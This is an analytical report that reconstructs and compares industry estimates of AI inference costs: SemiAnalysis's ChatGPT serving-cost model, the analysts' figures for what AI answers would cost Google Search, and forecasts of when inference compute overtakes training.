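# SemiAnalysis and industry analyst estimates of AI inference costs and inference's share of compute demand

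## How did SemiAnalysis arrive at $694,444 a day for ChatGPT?

AI inference means running a trained machine-learning model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Training is the computation that builds or improves the model beforehand. A developer pays for a training run once per version of a model but pays for inference on every request. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and inference takes more computation as the number of tokens grows. Both training and inference run mostly on accelerators, chips built or adapted for AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Buyers usually price them by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour.

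AI companies publish little about these costs, so outside analysts estimate them. Meyer (2024) noted in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that OpenAI and Google do not disclose precisely what they spend on training. In early 2023, the public knew even less about the cost of serving models to users. Analysts at banks write mainly for investors, and those at consultancies for companies and governments. SemiAnalysis, a research firm founded by Dylan Patel, sells newsletter subscriptions and cost models, surveys buyers of computing power and has done due diligence for venture capital investors.

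### The published assumptions

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 9 February, Patel and Ahmad (2023) estimated in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* that the chatbot cost $694,444 a day in computing hardware.

SemiAnalysis assumed that 13 million people used ChatGPT each day, that each received 15 responses, and that the average response took 2,000 tokens. It based the model on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). GPT-3 is a dense network, meaning that it uses every parameter to produce each token. SemiAnalysis also assumed a hidden dimension (the width of the model's internal layers) of about 16,000 and a sequence length (the most text the model can handle at once) of 4,000 tokens.

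Patel and Ahmad assumed that ChatGPT ran on Nvidia A100 GPUs, eight to a server, using int8, a number format that takes one byte per parameter. They assumed that the GPUs were idle half the time and cost $1 an hour each. They also assumed that busy GPUs reached twice the arithmetic utilisation of FasterTransformer, Nvidia's software library for running language models, with a latency under two seconds. These assumptions gave 28,936 GPUs in 3,617 servers and a cost of 0.36 cents per query. The same article applied that cost to every Google search and got a total of $36 billion a year.

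SemiAnalysis gives all of these inputs and results in the free part of the article and invites readers to challenge them. The performance figures for Nvidia's newer H100 chip, the cost comparison with Google's TPUs and the discussion of sequence length, latency and possible savings are behind the paywall. The estimate assumes double the speed of a FasterTransformer baseline, but the free part doesn't give that baseline either.

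### Rebuilding the figure

Patel and Ahmad gave the inputs and the results but not the steps between them, so the arithmetic from here on is a reconstruction.

Thirteen million users receiving 15 responses each make 195 million responses a day, or 390 billion tokens. Running 28,936 GPUs for 24 hours at $1 per GPU-hour costs $694,464, which is $20 more than the headline figure because the GPU count is rounded up to fill whole servers. The daily cost works out to 0.356 cents per response.

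The $694,444 figure is less exact than it looks. It equals 2.5 billion GPU-seconds at $1 per GPU-hour, so SemiAnalysis's cost model probably contains a round number. Dividing 2.5 billion GPU-seconds by 195 million responses gives 12.82 GPU-seconds per response. The article's hardware count for Google, 4,102,568 GPUs for 320,000 searches a second, gives the same 12.82.

The speed of the chips follows from the other figures. To produce 390 billion tokens a day, each GPU must average 156 tokens a second around the clock, or 312 a second while busy. A dense model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, or 350 billion operations per token in this case. Each GPU therefore performs about 55 trillion operations a second on average and about 109 trillion when busy. Nvidia rates the A100 at a peak of 624 trillion operations a second in int8 and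 312 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. A busy GPU would run at 17.5% of its int8 peak, or at 35% of its 16-bit peak if the int8 format applied only to storing the parameters.

The assumed speed seems well within reach for a service with millions of daily users. *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023) put the ceiling for training on A100s at about 60% of peak. Inference usually does worse because the chip has to fetch every parameter from memory for each token it generates, a constraint that *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) describes as the real obstacle to serving large models. An int8 copy of GPT-3 occupies 175 gigabytes, and the eight A100s of one server, each reading about 2 terabytes a second, need about 11 milliseconds to read it. One pass can serve many users together, and a server would have to handle at least 27 conversations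 at a time to reach the assumed speed. The two-second latency is harder to explain. At 11 milliseconds a token, a 2,000-token answer takes at least 22 seconds, so the limit cannot refer to an entire average response.

The hardware side of the model is consistent, and the uncertainty is mostly in the inputs. In the table below, one or two inputs change at a time and cost scales in proportion. This is a simplification, because real server costs do not fall exactly in proportion to answer length or model size.

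| Assumption changed | Cost per day | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | $694,000 | 0.36 cents |
| 1,000 tokens per response | $347,000 | 0.18 cents |
| 500 tokens per response | $174,000 | 0.09 cents |
| $1.50 per GPU-hour | $1,042,000 | 0.53 cents |
| 70 billion parameters | $278,000 | 0.14 cents |
| GPUs idle a quarter of the time | $463,000 | 0.24 cents |
| No gain over FasterTransformer | $1,389,000 | 0.71 cents |
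| 500 tokens and 70 billion parameters | $69,000 | 0.04 cents |
| $1.50 and no gain over FasterTransformer | $2,083,000 | 1.07 cents |

The assumed response length, 2,000 tokens, looks like the weakest input. That is roughly 1,500 English words, which is long for an average answer. The figure is more plausible if it includes the user's question and the earlier conversation, but then the model overstates the cost, because a GPU can process input tokens together but must generate output tokens one at a time.

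The assumed GPU price of $1 per A100-hour is, if anything, too low. Sixteen days before the ChatGPT estimate, Patel had used $1.50 as the going rate for large clusters, based on a survey of startups and enterprises. He also cited a list price of $1.36 on Microsoft's Azure cloud for a three-year commitment. OpenAI could plausibly have paid $1, since it was a very large customer and Microsoft had invested billions in it, but the figure is a guess about a private contract.

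Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland had already estimated the cost at $100,000 a day, or $3 million a month (Hetzner, 2023, *ChatGPT moves to cash in on its fame*). That is about a seventh of the SemiAnalysis figure and well within the table's range. Either responses of about 290 tokens or a smaller number of users would be enough to close the gap. A smaller number of users is likely part of the explanation, since the service was still growing fast.

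### Altman's "eye-watering" costs

Patel and Ahmad wrote that their result "lines up with" a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and with an interview. On 5 December 2022, days after ChatGPT's launch, Altman called the compute costs "eye-watering" and said that OpenAI would have to charge for the service at some point. Reuters' *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* reports that Altman put the cost at a couple of cents or more per conversation.

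Altman's figure is compatible with 0.36 cents per response because a conversation normally holds several responses. At that rate, five or six responses would cost 2 cents, and a user who had all 15 of the day's responses in one conversation would cost 5.3 cents. But his figure would also fit a cost of 0.2 cents per response with ten responses per conversation, or a full cent with two. Altman gave neither an exact amount nor a number of responses, so his remark rules out only estimates that are wrong by a large factor, and it might not rule out Goldstein's.

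### Did a week of serving cost more than training?

The article claims that the cost of inference for ChatGPT exceeds the training cost "on a weekly basis". At $694,444 a day, inference costs about $4.9 million a week. Whether that is more than the training cost depends on which training one counts.

The claim holds easily for a single training run of GPT-3's size. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token, three times as many as inference. At early 2023 prices, the run would have cost roughly $1 million on A100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak and costing $1.50 an hour each. That is less than the cost of serving ChatGPT for two days. Under the published assumptions, ChatGPT handled more tokens every day than GPT-3 was trained on. Commercial offers at the time also support the claim. Patel reported that MosaicML would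 train a model of GPT-3 quality for less than $500,000 and one of 70 billion parameters for about $2.5 million.

These prices cover one successful run. Patel's estimates of training costs left out staff, data gathering, recovery from failures and the experiments that come before a final run. Patel estimated that training a larger, dense model with one trillion parameters would cost about $300 million, enough to run ChatGPT for more than a year at the February rate. By July 2023, Patel and Wong put the compute to train a model at tens if not hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $50 million would pay for ten weeks of serving.

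The claim is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's total spending. Fortune's figures for 2022, which TweakTown repeats, include about $416 million for computing and data, or $8 million a week. Hardly any of that can have gone to ChatGPT, which existed for only one month of the year, although some of it paid for running OpenAI's other products. If the claim means that OpenAI spent more each week on running ChatGPT than on developing models, these figures count against it, but the company's later accounts are better evidence.

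SemiAnalysis had been more careful in January, when Patel wrote that most hardware costs would "eventually" come from inference. In July Patel and Wong wrote that inference exceeded training "by multiple folds", but they gave no time period, so the ratio cannot really be checked. The daily figure also stayed in use after its assumptions were partly out of date. According to TweakTown, Patel told The Information in April 2023 that ChatGPT's servers might be costing OpenAI as much as $700,000 a day. By then paying users had access to GPT-4, a larger model that Patel and Wong describe as sparse, meaning that only some of its parameters are used for each token. The February estimate assumed GPT-3, a dense model, which was no longer all that OpenAI was serving.

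### How SemiAnalysis estimates serving costs now

SemiAnalysis assumed the speed of the chips in its February 2023 model, but it now measures speed with an open-source benchmark. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) launched the benchmark in *InferenceMAX™* in October 2025, and the firm has since renamed it InferenceX. It runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on accelerators from Nvidia, AMD and others, and records throughput, the number of tokens per second that each chip handles. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, each result links to a public log and to the script that produced it, so an outsider with the same hardware can repeat the test, which was not possible with the 2023 model.

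Throughput turns into money by way of an hourly cost for the chip. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* gives the formula, which in words is:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost per chip × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per chip)

In a comparison from autumn 2026, SemiAnalysis measured DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Nvidia's B200. Each chip produced 7,947 tokens a second, or 28.6 million an hour, while each user received 159 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* gives the B200's cost as $1.73 an hour, which works out to 6 cents per million tokens.

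The same formula applied to the 2023 cost model (156 tokens a second, $1 an hour) gives $1.78 per million tokens, about thirty times the 6 cents for the B200 test, but the two figures cover different kinds of tokens. The B200 test imitates coding agents, which work through a task in many steps and send the growing record of their work back to the model at each one. The server has already processed most of that input and keeps it in a cache. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes DeepSeek V4 runs in which the median request had about 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. At 6 cents per million, such a request costs about half a cent, more than a ChatGPT response cost in the 2023 cost model. A somewhat fairer comparison uses output tokens alone. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts these at about $0.56 per million for an older model, DeepSeek R1, on B200s at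 50 tokens a second per user, around a third of $1.78.

The cost per token depends as much on the speed each user gets as on the chip. A server that works on many requests at once spreads its hourly cost over more tokens, but each user waits longer for the next one. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's GB200, SemiAnalysis found a cost of 1.7 cents per million tokens at 111 tokens a second per user and 12.2 cents at 227, so roughly doubling the speed multiplied the cost by about seven. In a May 2026 test with fixed input and output lengths, SemiAnalysis recorded $18.72 per million tokens with one request at a time and 7 cents with 4,096 at once, for the same model on the same type of chip. Software also affects the cost. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* showed that serving the open-weight model GLM 5.2/5.3 on B200s cost 53% less than in a result from 2 October.

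These figures come from server tests, which differ from commercial service in several ways. Until 2026 the benchmark used random text with caching turned off. The newer AgentX test replays 393 recorded sessions from SemiAnalysis's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. SemiAnalysis's *AgentX Methodology* explains that the replay keeps the lengths, timing and branching of the requests but replaces the text with synthetic tokens, and that it cannot reproduce anything the provider does that the customer can't see. The replay is much closer to real traffic than random text is, but one firm's programming sessions are a poor guide to what ChatGPT's users ask for. Nvidia and AMD have also supplied hardware and engineers to tune the systems, so the results are probably closer to the best case than to the typical one.

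The benchmark leaves out idle time, which was 50% in the 2023 model. Patel and colleagues used the benchmark to estimate the margins of Crusoe, a cloud company that charged $5.40 per million output tokens for DeepSeek R1. They estimated a cost of no more than $2.955 and a gross margin of up to 45%, but warned that this calculation ignored downtime and underuse. If Crusoe's chips were idle half the time, the cost would double to $5.91 and the company would lose money on every output token.

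The benchmark also cannot run the models that most people pay for, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the parameters of their leading models. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a stand-in for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5, because they believe those models are about the same size as K3.

The hourly cost is still an estimate, as it was in 2023. SemiAnalysis bases it on its price surveys and its model of what a very large cloud company pays to own and run the chip, whereas an AI company that rents its chips pays a negotiated price. SemiAnalysis's hourly cost for a GB200 fell from $2.21 in its May 2026 price set to $1.86 in its July set, which lowers every cost per token on that chip by 16% if throughput is unchanged.

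## Why did estimates of the cost of AI search range from $3 billion to $36 billion?

In February 2023, analysts published three estimates of what Google would pay to answer searches with a language model. SemiAnalysis put the extra cost at $36 billion a year and, four days later, at $3 billion. Morgan Stanley put it at $6 billion. Each total is the number of searches Google handles, multiplied by the share that get an AI answer and the cost per answer. Some of the differences between the analysts' inputs cancel out, so the totals understate how much they disagreed.

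### The $36 billion thought experiment

Patel and Ahmad made the first estimate the week Microsoft announced a version of Bing that used an OpenAI model. Citing unnamed sources, they put Google's traffic at about 320,000 searches a second, or 10.1 trillion a year. At 0.36 cents each, their estimate for a ChatGPT response, those searches would cost $36 billion a year. Calculating from the hardware gives about the same total, since Google would need 4.1 million A100 GPUs, which cost $35.9 billion a year at $1 an hour each. Buying the servers and networking equipment would cost more than $100 billion.

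Patel and Ahmad wrote that this was "never going to happen" and called it a "fun thought experiment" that assumed no improvement in software or hardware. But the article's subtitle described $30 billion of Google profit "Evaporating Overnight", which a hurried reader could have taken as a forecast.

The share of Google's search profit that AI answers would consume depends on how much Google earns per search. Google's Search business took in $162.45 billion in 2022, or 1.61 cents for each of 10.1 trillion searches. Google Services, the division that includes Search, YouTube, subscriptions and devices, had an operating margin of 34.15%. Patel and Ahmad applied that margin to Search and estimated a cost of 1.06 cents per search, which leaves a profit of 0.55 cents. They concluded that an AI answer had to cost well under 0.5 cents, or search would become "tremendously unprofitable". At 0.36 cents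 each, AI answers would consume about two thirds of the profit.

### The revision to $3 billion

On 13 February, Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Peeling The Onion's Layers*, replaced the thought experiment with a more realistic search product. They looked at 84 answers from the new Bing and found an average of about 350 tokens, including tokens the user never sees, compared with the 2,000 they had assumed for ChatGPT. They also assumed that 20% of searches would need no language model. The 2,000 most common keywords make up 12.2% of searches, and many other searches are navigational, where the user only wants to reach a particular site. Google could also use its own TPUs, which they considered a significant advantage over Nvidia servers.

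Shorter answers make by far the largest difference, cutting the estimate from $36 billion to $6.3 billion. Leaving out a fifth of searches lowers it to $5 billion. To reach $3 billion, the TPUs would have to be about 40% cheaper for the same work. Patel and Ahmad did not state that saving in the free part of the article, so the 40% is inferred from their total.

The revised estimate omits some costs and some savings. It scales cost with the length of the answer, but a model that answers from search results also uses computation to read them. Patel and Ahmad called their analysis "overly simplistic" because it covered only answering queries live, not using language models to crawl the web, build the index or choose advertisements. They also left out savings from newer chips and more efficient models. They estimated that the hardware, including data centres, would cost about $20 billion.

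They also gave a reason to doubt that Google would use a model of GPT-3's size. PaLM, one of Google's large models, could read only 60 tokens and write 20 within two seconds, even on 64 TPUs. A 350-token answer would have taken far too long for search. Google had already chosen a lightweight version of its LaMDA model for Bard, its first chatbot, and a smaller model is cheaper as well as faster.

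When Patel and Ahmad restated the original estimate, they mistakenly wrote that the $36 billion would cut the Services division's annual net income from $55.5 billion to $19.5 billion. The $55.5 billion is 34.15% of Search revenue alone, so it is an estimate of Search's operating income and leaves out whatever the rest of the division earned.

### Morgan Stanley's $6 billion

Morgan Stanley started from a much lower number of searches. According to Reuters, the bank estimated that Google handled 3.3 trillion searches in 2022, at a cost of about a fifth of a cent each. Boughedda reported for Investing.com that the bank expected an AI answer to add between 0.22 and 2.2 cents to the cost of a search. Every 10% of searches that moved to language models would add about $1.2 billion to Google's operating expenses in 2024, so moving half would add $6 billion.

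If volume stays at 3.3 trillion searches, 10% is 330 billion, and $1.2 billion works out to 0.36 cents per search, the same unit cost SemiAnalysis used for its $36 billion estimate. SemiAnalysis assumed three times as many searches and an AI answer for all of them instead of half, which explains almost all of the gap. The table's costs per answer for the two smaller estimates are calculated from the published totals.

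| Estimate | Searches a year | Share with an AI answer | Cost per AI answer | Added cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Ahmad, 9 February | 10.1 trillion | 100% | 0.36 cents | $36 billion |
| Patel and Ahmad, 13 February | 10.1 trillion | 80% | 0.04 cents | $3 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | 3.3 trillion | 50% | 0.36 cents | $6 billion |

The match between Morgan Stanley's and SemiAnalysis's figures of 0.36 cents looks like a coincidence. Reuters reported that Morgan Stanley's $6 billion estimate assumed answers of 50 words, or roughly 67 tokens. SemiAnalysis's 0.36 cents covered 2,000 tokens, so the bank's cost per token was about 30 times higher. The bank used Microsoft's cloud prices for A100 GPUs, an assumed 50% gross margin for Microsoft, and its own estimates of ChatGPT's size and speed. If it had used SemiAnalysis's cost per token, half of Google's searches would have cost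 about $200 million a year.

The $3 billion and $6 billion estimates, which Reuters described as similar bills that analysts had reached in different ways, are similar only in their totals. Morgan Stanley's $6 billion covers 1.65 trillion answers, while SemiAnalysis's $3 billion covers about 8.1 trillion, at a tenth of the cost per answer.

Morgan Stanley's headline figure of $6 billion was near the bottom of its own range. If language models handled half of searches, the annual cost would be $3.6 billion at 0.22 cents per answer and $36 billion at 2.2 cents. The bank's analysts also said that natural-language queries could be five times as expensive on average. That would raise the cost per query from 0.2 cents to one cent, and each 10% of searches handled by language models would add $2.6 billion instead of $1.2 billion.

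People in the industry also disagreed about how much more an AI search costs than a keyword search. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search, though he called the problem "a couple year problem at worst". Richard Socher, who ran the search engine You.com, said that adding AI chat and other generative features had raised its expenses by 30% to 50%. Socher's figure comes from a working service, but it is a percentage of a small company's expenses, so it is of little use for estimating Google's cost per search.

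### How many searches does Google handle?

Google's own count is closer to Morgan Stanley's figure than to SemiAnalysis's. Google reported at least 2 trillion searches a year from 2016 and more than 5 trillion in 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*. The newer number comes from internal data of January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025). Google gave only a minimum, so the true count could be higher, but 5 trillion a year is about 159,000 searches a second, half of what SemiAnalysis had assumed for a date two years earlier. Morgan Stanley's figure of 3.3 trillion for 2022 falls between Google's two numbers.

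The lower search count makes AI answers look more affordable, because Google's revenue is known and fewer searches mean more revenue per search. The following table repeats SemiAnalysis's calculation for 2022 with different search volumes, keeping its 34.15% margin and its cost of 0.36 cents per answer.

| Searches a year | Revenue per search | Profit per search | Cost of AI answers for all searches | Share of Search profit consumed |
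|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1 trillion (SemiAnalysis) | 1.61 cents | 0.55 cents | $35.9 billion | 65% |
| 5 trillion (Google, 2025) | 3.25 cents | 1.11 cents | $17.8 billion | 32% |
| 3.3 trillion (Morgan Stanley) | 4.92 cents | 1.68 cents | $11.8 billion | 21% |

SemiAnalysis's ceiling of about 0.5 cents thus becomes 1.1 cents at Google's 2025 volume and 1.7 cents at Morgan Stanley's. Answers at ChatGPT's estimated cost would have been expensive, but they would not have brought Search close to a loss. The ceiling is also an average, and searches differ in how much they earn. In their sequel, Patel and Ahmad quote a statement from Google that 80% of searches show no ads at the top of the results. A search for a product probably earns enough to cover an expensive answer, while a search that shows no ads brings in no revenue to cover it.

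### What happened to Google's profits

Google has since put language models into search on a very large scale through AI Overviews, which are written summaries above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, a conversational form of search. Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report* gives AI Mode 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025. Alphabet's chief executive reported that by July 2026 AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users and Google had merged the two features into one search experience (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). These user counts do not give the share of searches that receive an AI answer, which the 2023 estimates had to assume.

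Google describes the cost of these answers only in relative terms. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai said that the cost of "core AI responses" had fallen more than 30% since Google moved AI Overviews and AI Mode to its Gemini 3 model. In July, he said that AI Mode responses cost less than at any time since launch. Because the starting cost is unknown, neither statement can confirm or refute the estimates of 0.36 cents and 0.04 cents.

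The closest public test of the lost-profit forecast is the operating margin of Google Services, which was 34.15% in 2022. The margin calculated from quarterly results in Alphabet (2025) was 40.3% for the third quarter of 2024 and 38.5% for the third quarter of 2025. Alphabet reported 45.3% for the first quarter of 2026.

The margin has probably fallen since then. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives third-quarter operating income of $40.58 billion for the whole company and $11.12 billion for Google Cloud. The remaining $29.46 billion is Services' operating income minus the losses of Alphabet's smaller ventures and its central costs. Those losses and costs totaled about $5.9 billion a year earlier and $7.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If they were in that range again, Services earned $35 billion to $37 billion on revenue of $96.3 billion,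 a margin of 37% or 38%. Part of any fall may be unrelated to AI. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing includes a $1.0 billion charge for two European fines, about 1% of Services revenue.

Even with an operating margin of 37%, Alphabet's Services division is more profitable than it was before AI search. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted in 2023 that the gross margin of search would "drop forever". Alphabet does not report a gross margin for Search, but a fall on the scale of SemiAnalysis's thought experiment would have shown up in the division's operating margin. The estimated cost of $36 billion a year, or $9 billion a quarter, would equal 10% of the division's revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

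The pressure visible so far is on revenue. AI Mode earns less per query than ordinary search, and Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said this was one reason Search revenue growth slowed from 17% to 12% in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). Rijo found that paid clicks rose by 8% in that quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, although Pichai said that the number of queries was growing at its fastest rate in five years. In 2023, Patel and Ahmad had warned that ads would be hard to fit into a model's answer. They also expected search volume to fall as results improved, but Google reports that it has grown. Schindler said that most AI Mode queries are additional ones, so they bring some new revenue as well as new costs. The 2023 estimates mostly treated AI answers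 as a cost added to a fixed number of searches.

Google's accounts don't show what an AI answer costs or what the margin would have been without AI. If Google gave an AI answer to 5 trillion searches a year and paid the full 0.36 cents for each, the bill would be $17.8 billion, about 5% of Services revenue at the rate of early 2026. Growth elsewhere in the division could easily have hidden that expense.

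Alphabet's accounts give a rough limit on how much the cost of serving AI answers has grown. In the first quarter of 2026, the company's cost of revenue, excluding payments to partners that send it traffic, was $26 billion. That was about $3.4 billion (15%) more than a year earlier, and Alphabet attributed the increase mainly to depreciation, YouTube content and pay. If the other costs in this category did not shrink, the cost of serving AI answers rose by less than $14 billion at an annual rate while Google expanded AI Mode worldwide. The true increase is probably much smaller, because the category also includes the costs of the fast-growing Cloud business.

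Today's margin also reflects only part of what Google has spent on hardware, because companies deduct the cost of servers and data centres from profit over several years. TechSpot reports that Alphabet expects capital expenditure of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026. That is about twice the $100 billion of hardware that Patel and Ahmad thought Google would never buy for search, although Alphabet's spending also supports Cloud customers and the training of new models.

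## When do analysts expect inference to overtake training, and how do they get their dates?

The chips that answer searches can also train models, so anyone forecasting demand for chips, power or buildings has to guess how much will go to each use. The split affects where companies build. According to McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* (December 2025), training sites can be in remote places with plenty of power and land, and their server racks each draw 100 to 200 kilowatts or more. Inference sites have to be closer to cities so that answers arrive quickly, and their racks each draw 30 to 150 kilowatts.

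Forecasters disagree by almost a decade about the crossover, the year in which inference first takes more than half of the combined total. Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026), a press release from a technology research firm, gives the earliest date. ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) gives the latest. The consultancies McKinsey and Deloitte give dates in between, as does the property company JLL in its *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook* (2026). The bank Barclays made its forecast in December 2024, and Wallstreetcn's *How much computing power does the Agent need?* (2024) reported the details.

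| Forecaster | Published | Unit | Scope | Inference passes training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurum Group | August 2026 | Dollars | Managed AI platform services | 2025, after parity in 2024 |
| Deloitte | Late 2025 | Computation | All AI computing | 2026 (two thirds, after half in 2025) |
| Barclays, via Wallstreetcn | December 2024 | Computation | Generative AI | 2026 at the latest (over 70%) |
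| JLL | 2026 | Workloads | Data centres worldwide | 2027 |
| McKinsey | December 2025 | Gigawatts | Data centres worldwide | "By 2030" |
| ABI Research | Second quarter of 2026 | Gigawatts | External cloud workloads | 2033 |

### How unit and scope move the date

Futurum Group counts what customers pay for managed services, which it puts at $23.1 billion for inference and $16.3 billion for training in 2025. Those sums are small next to the $300 billion to $400 billion that Deloitte thinks the industry invested in data centres that year. A company that trains a model on its own chips buys no managed service, so Futurum's total probably leaves out most of the training at Google or Meta. That would make inference appear to overtake training earlier than it does.

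ABI Research has the opposite bias. It counts only "external" cloud workloads, which appear to be those that cloud companies run for their customers. That would exclude the AI answers in Google's own search engine but include a developer's training run on rented chips. The resulting totals are small. *Inside the Fast-Rising AI Inference Market* (2026) puts inference at 2 gigawatts in 2026, about a tenth of McKinsey's figure for 2025.

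JLL and McKinsey disagree on how much of the world's data centre work is AI. JLL puts AI at about a quarter of all workloads in 2025, which would be roughly 26 of its 103 gigawatts. McKinsey estimates 44 of 82 gigawatts, more than half.

The starting point matters because the forecast growth rates are so close together. If both uses grow steadily, the time to the crossover is:

years to crossover = ln(training ÷ inference today) ÷ ln((1 + inference growth) ÷ (1 + training growth))

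Futurum expects inference to grow by 35.8% a year and training by 21.0%, while McKinsey expects 35% and 22%. The two forecasts differ mainly in inference's share in 2025, which is 58.6% for Futurum and 47.5% for McKinsey. The table below applies McKinsey's growth rates to different starting shares, counting from the end of 2025.

| Inference share in 2025 | Years to crossover | Date |
|---|---|---|
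| 47.5% (McKinsey) | 1.0 | End of 2026 |
| 45% | 2.0 | End of 2027 |
| 40% | 4.0 | End of 2029 |
| 33% | 6.9 | Late 2032 |

Nobody outside the companies can measure inference's current share of compute well, and an error of 15 percentage points in that share is enough to move the estimated crossover date by six years.

Changing the unit can also move the crossover date. McKinsey notes that operators can reuse older hardware for inference, and older chips do less computation per watt. Suppose the chips used for inference did half as much per watt as those used for training. When inference and training each drew half of the power, inference would be doing only a third of the computation. At McKinsey's growth rates, it would overtake training in operations almost seven years after it did in gigawatts. Inference's share can also be measured by revenue. Fortune (2025) reports that Jensen Huang,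 Nvidia's chief executive, put inference at more than 40% of AI-related revenue, but that figure can't be converted into a share of power or chips without knowing the prices.

Some of the work is also hard to classify. In reinforcement learning, a method for improving a model after its initial training, the model writes many answers and developers adjust it towards the better ones. Writing the answers is the same computation as inference, but its purpose is training. Deloitte repeats an Nvidia estimate that such "post-training" takes 30 times as much compute in aggregate as training the original model. If that estimate is roughly right, whether analysts count post-training as training or inference could by itself determine when inference overtakes training. ABI Research counts fine-tuning, one kind of post-training, as training, while Deloitte describes the newer techniques as a mix of the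 two.

### Barclays' forecast from users to chips

Barclays estimated demand from the bottom up. In the bank's public summary, O'Malley, Sandler and Young (2024) predicted a billion daily users of consumer AI by 2026. They also expected AI agents to take over 5% of about 7 billion enterprise tasks, up from 2.5% in 2025. An agent passes each request through the model several times, so it needs more computation than a chatbot. But they calculated that agents doing 2% of tasks would raise demand for inference compute by only 15%. At that rate, 5% of tasks would add about 38%, so the forecast seems to depend more on consumers than on agents.

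From this demand, Barclays concluded that the industry would need 14 times as many AI chips by 2027 as in late 2024. According to Wallstreetcn, the bank expected inference to take more than 70% of generative AI compute in 2026 and 4.5 times as much as training. Those two figures don't fit together well. If all compute goes to either training or inference, the 4.5 ratio gives inference an 82% share, which would be odd to describe as "more than 70%". Both figures could hold if the bank's total had a third component of about 14%, such as research experiments. But Wallstreetcn gives them for the same year with no difference in scope, and the bank's summary contains neither, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

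A later Barclays forecast seems more cautious. *Nvidia Fights to Stay One Step Ahead of AI's Many Evolutions* (The Daily Upside, March 2025) reports that the bank expected capital expenditure on inference for the most advanced models to rise from $122 billion in 2025 to $200 billion in 2026, overtaking training within two years. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because chips bought in one year are only part of those in use and the later forecast covers only the most advanced models. But if spending on inference was only just overtaking spending on training, a 4.5 to 1 ratio of inference to training in actual use by 2026 would be surprising. The article also reports that Morgan Stanley expected inference to take about 75% of the demand for computing power in US data centres "in the coming years", which is too vague to treat as a date.

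The assumption about users has held up fairly well. Google's AI Mode alone had more than a billion monthly users by July 2026. This doesn't establish a billion daily users across the industry, because daily users are fewer than monthly ones and many people use several products, but it makes the number plausible. Barclays was also close on chip spending. It thought spending would have to reach nearly $300 billion, four times what the industry was then planning, and by late 2025 Deloitte expected $250 billion to $300 billion for 2026. Neither result tests the 70% figure, because companies can use the same chips for training.

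### Does cheaper inference mean less of it?

O'Malley and colleagues wrote that the cost of a million tokens had fallen by 90% in 18 months and would keep falling. They argued that this would increase demand for chips, because cheaper compute "leads to more products and faster adoption". Wallstreetcn calls this the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

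The argument depends on usage growing very fast. A 90% price fall over 18 months is equivalent to 78% a year, so the number of tokens has to rise 4.6-fold every year to keep spending level. However, the price fall affects inference's share less than its size suggests, because cheaper chips also reduce the cost of training, leaving the split unchanged. Only savings specific to inference, such as smaller models or better caching, shift the balance towards training.

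McKinsey's forecast depends heavily on how large those savings turn out to be. It expects inference to grow from 20.9 gigawatts in 2025 to 93.3 in 2030, and training from 23.1 to 62.2. If each grew at a constant annual rate, both would reach 28.2 gigawatts one year after the 2025 figures, so inference would overtake training around the end of 2026. This calculation assumes that growth isn't concentrated in the later years. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* gives some support for that assumption, because its chart shows inference overtaking non-AI computing by 2029, as it also would at constant growth rates.

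McKinsey's text says only that inference will surpass training "by 2030", which is consistent with a crossover in 2026, but readers could take 2030 as the date. For 2030, the text puts inference at "a little more than half" of AI workloads and 30% to 40% of all data centre demand, while the chart's figures work out to higher shares, 60% and 43%.

McKinsey writes that better chips, smaller models and more efficient software, along with limits on power and permits, could slow growth to between 4% and 7% a year, which could keep inference from overtaking training by 2030. At those rates, inference would reach only 25 to 29 gigawatts in 2030. If training still grew as forecast, inference would be less than half its size, and would have needed to grow by about 24% a year to draw level. If the slowdown hit both uses equally, inference's share would stay at 47.5%, still short of overtaking training.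 McKinsey gives no probability for the slow case.

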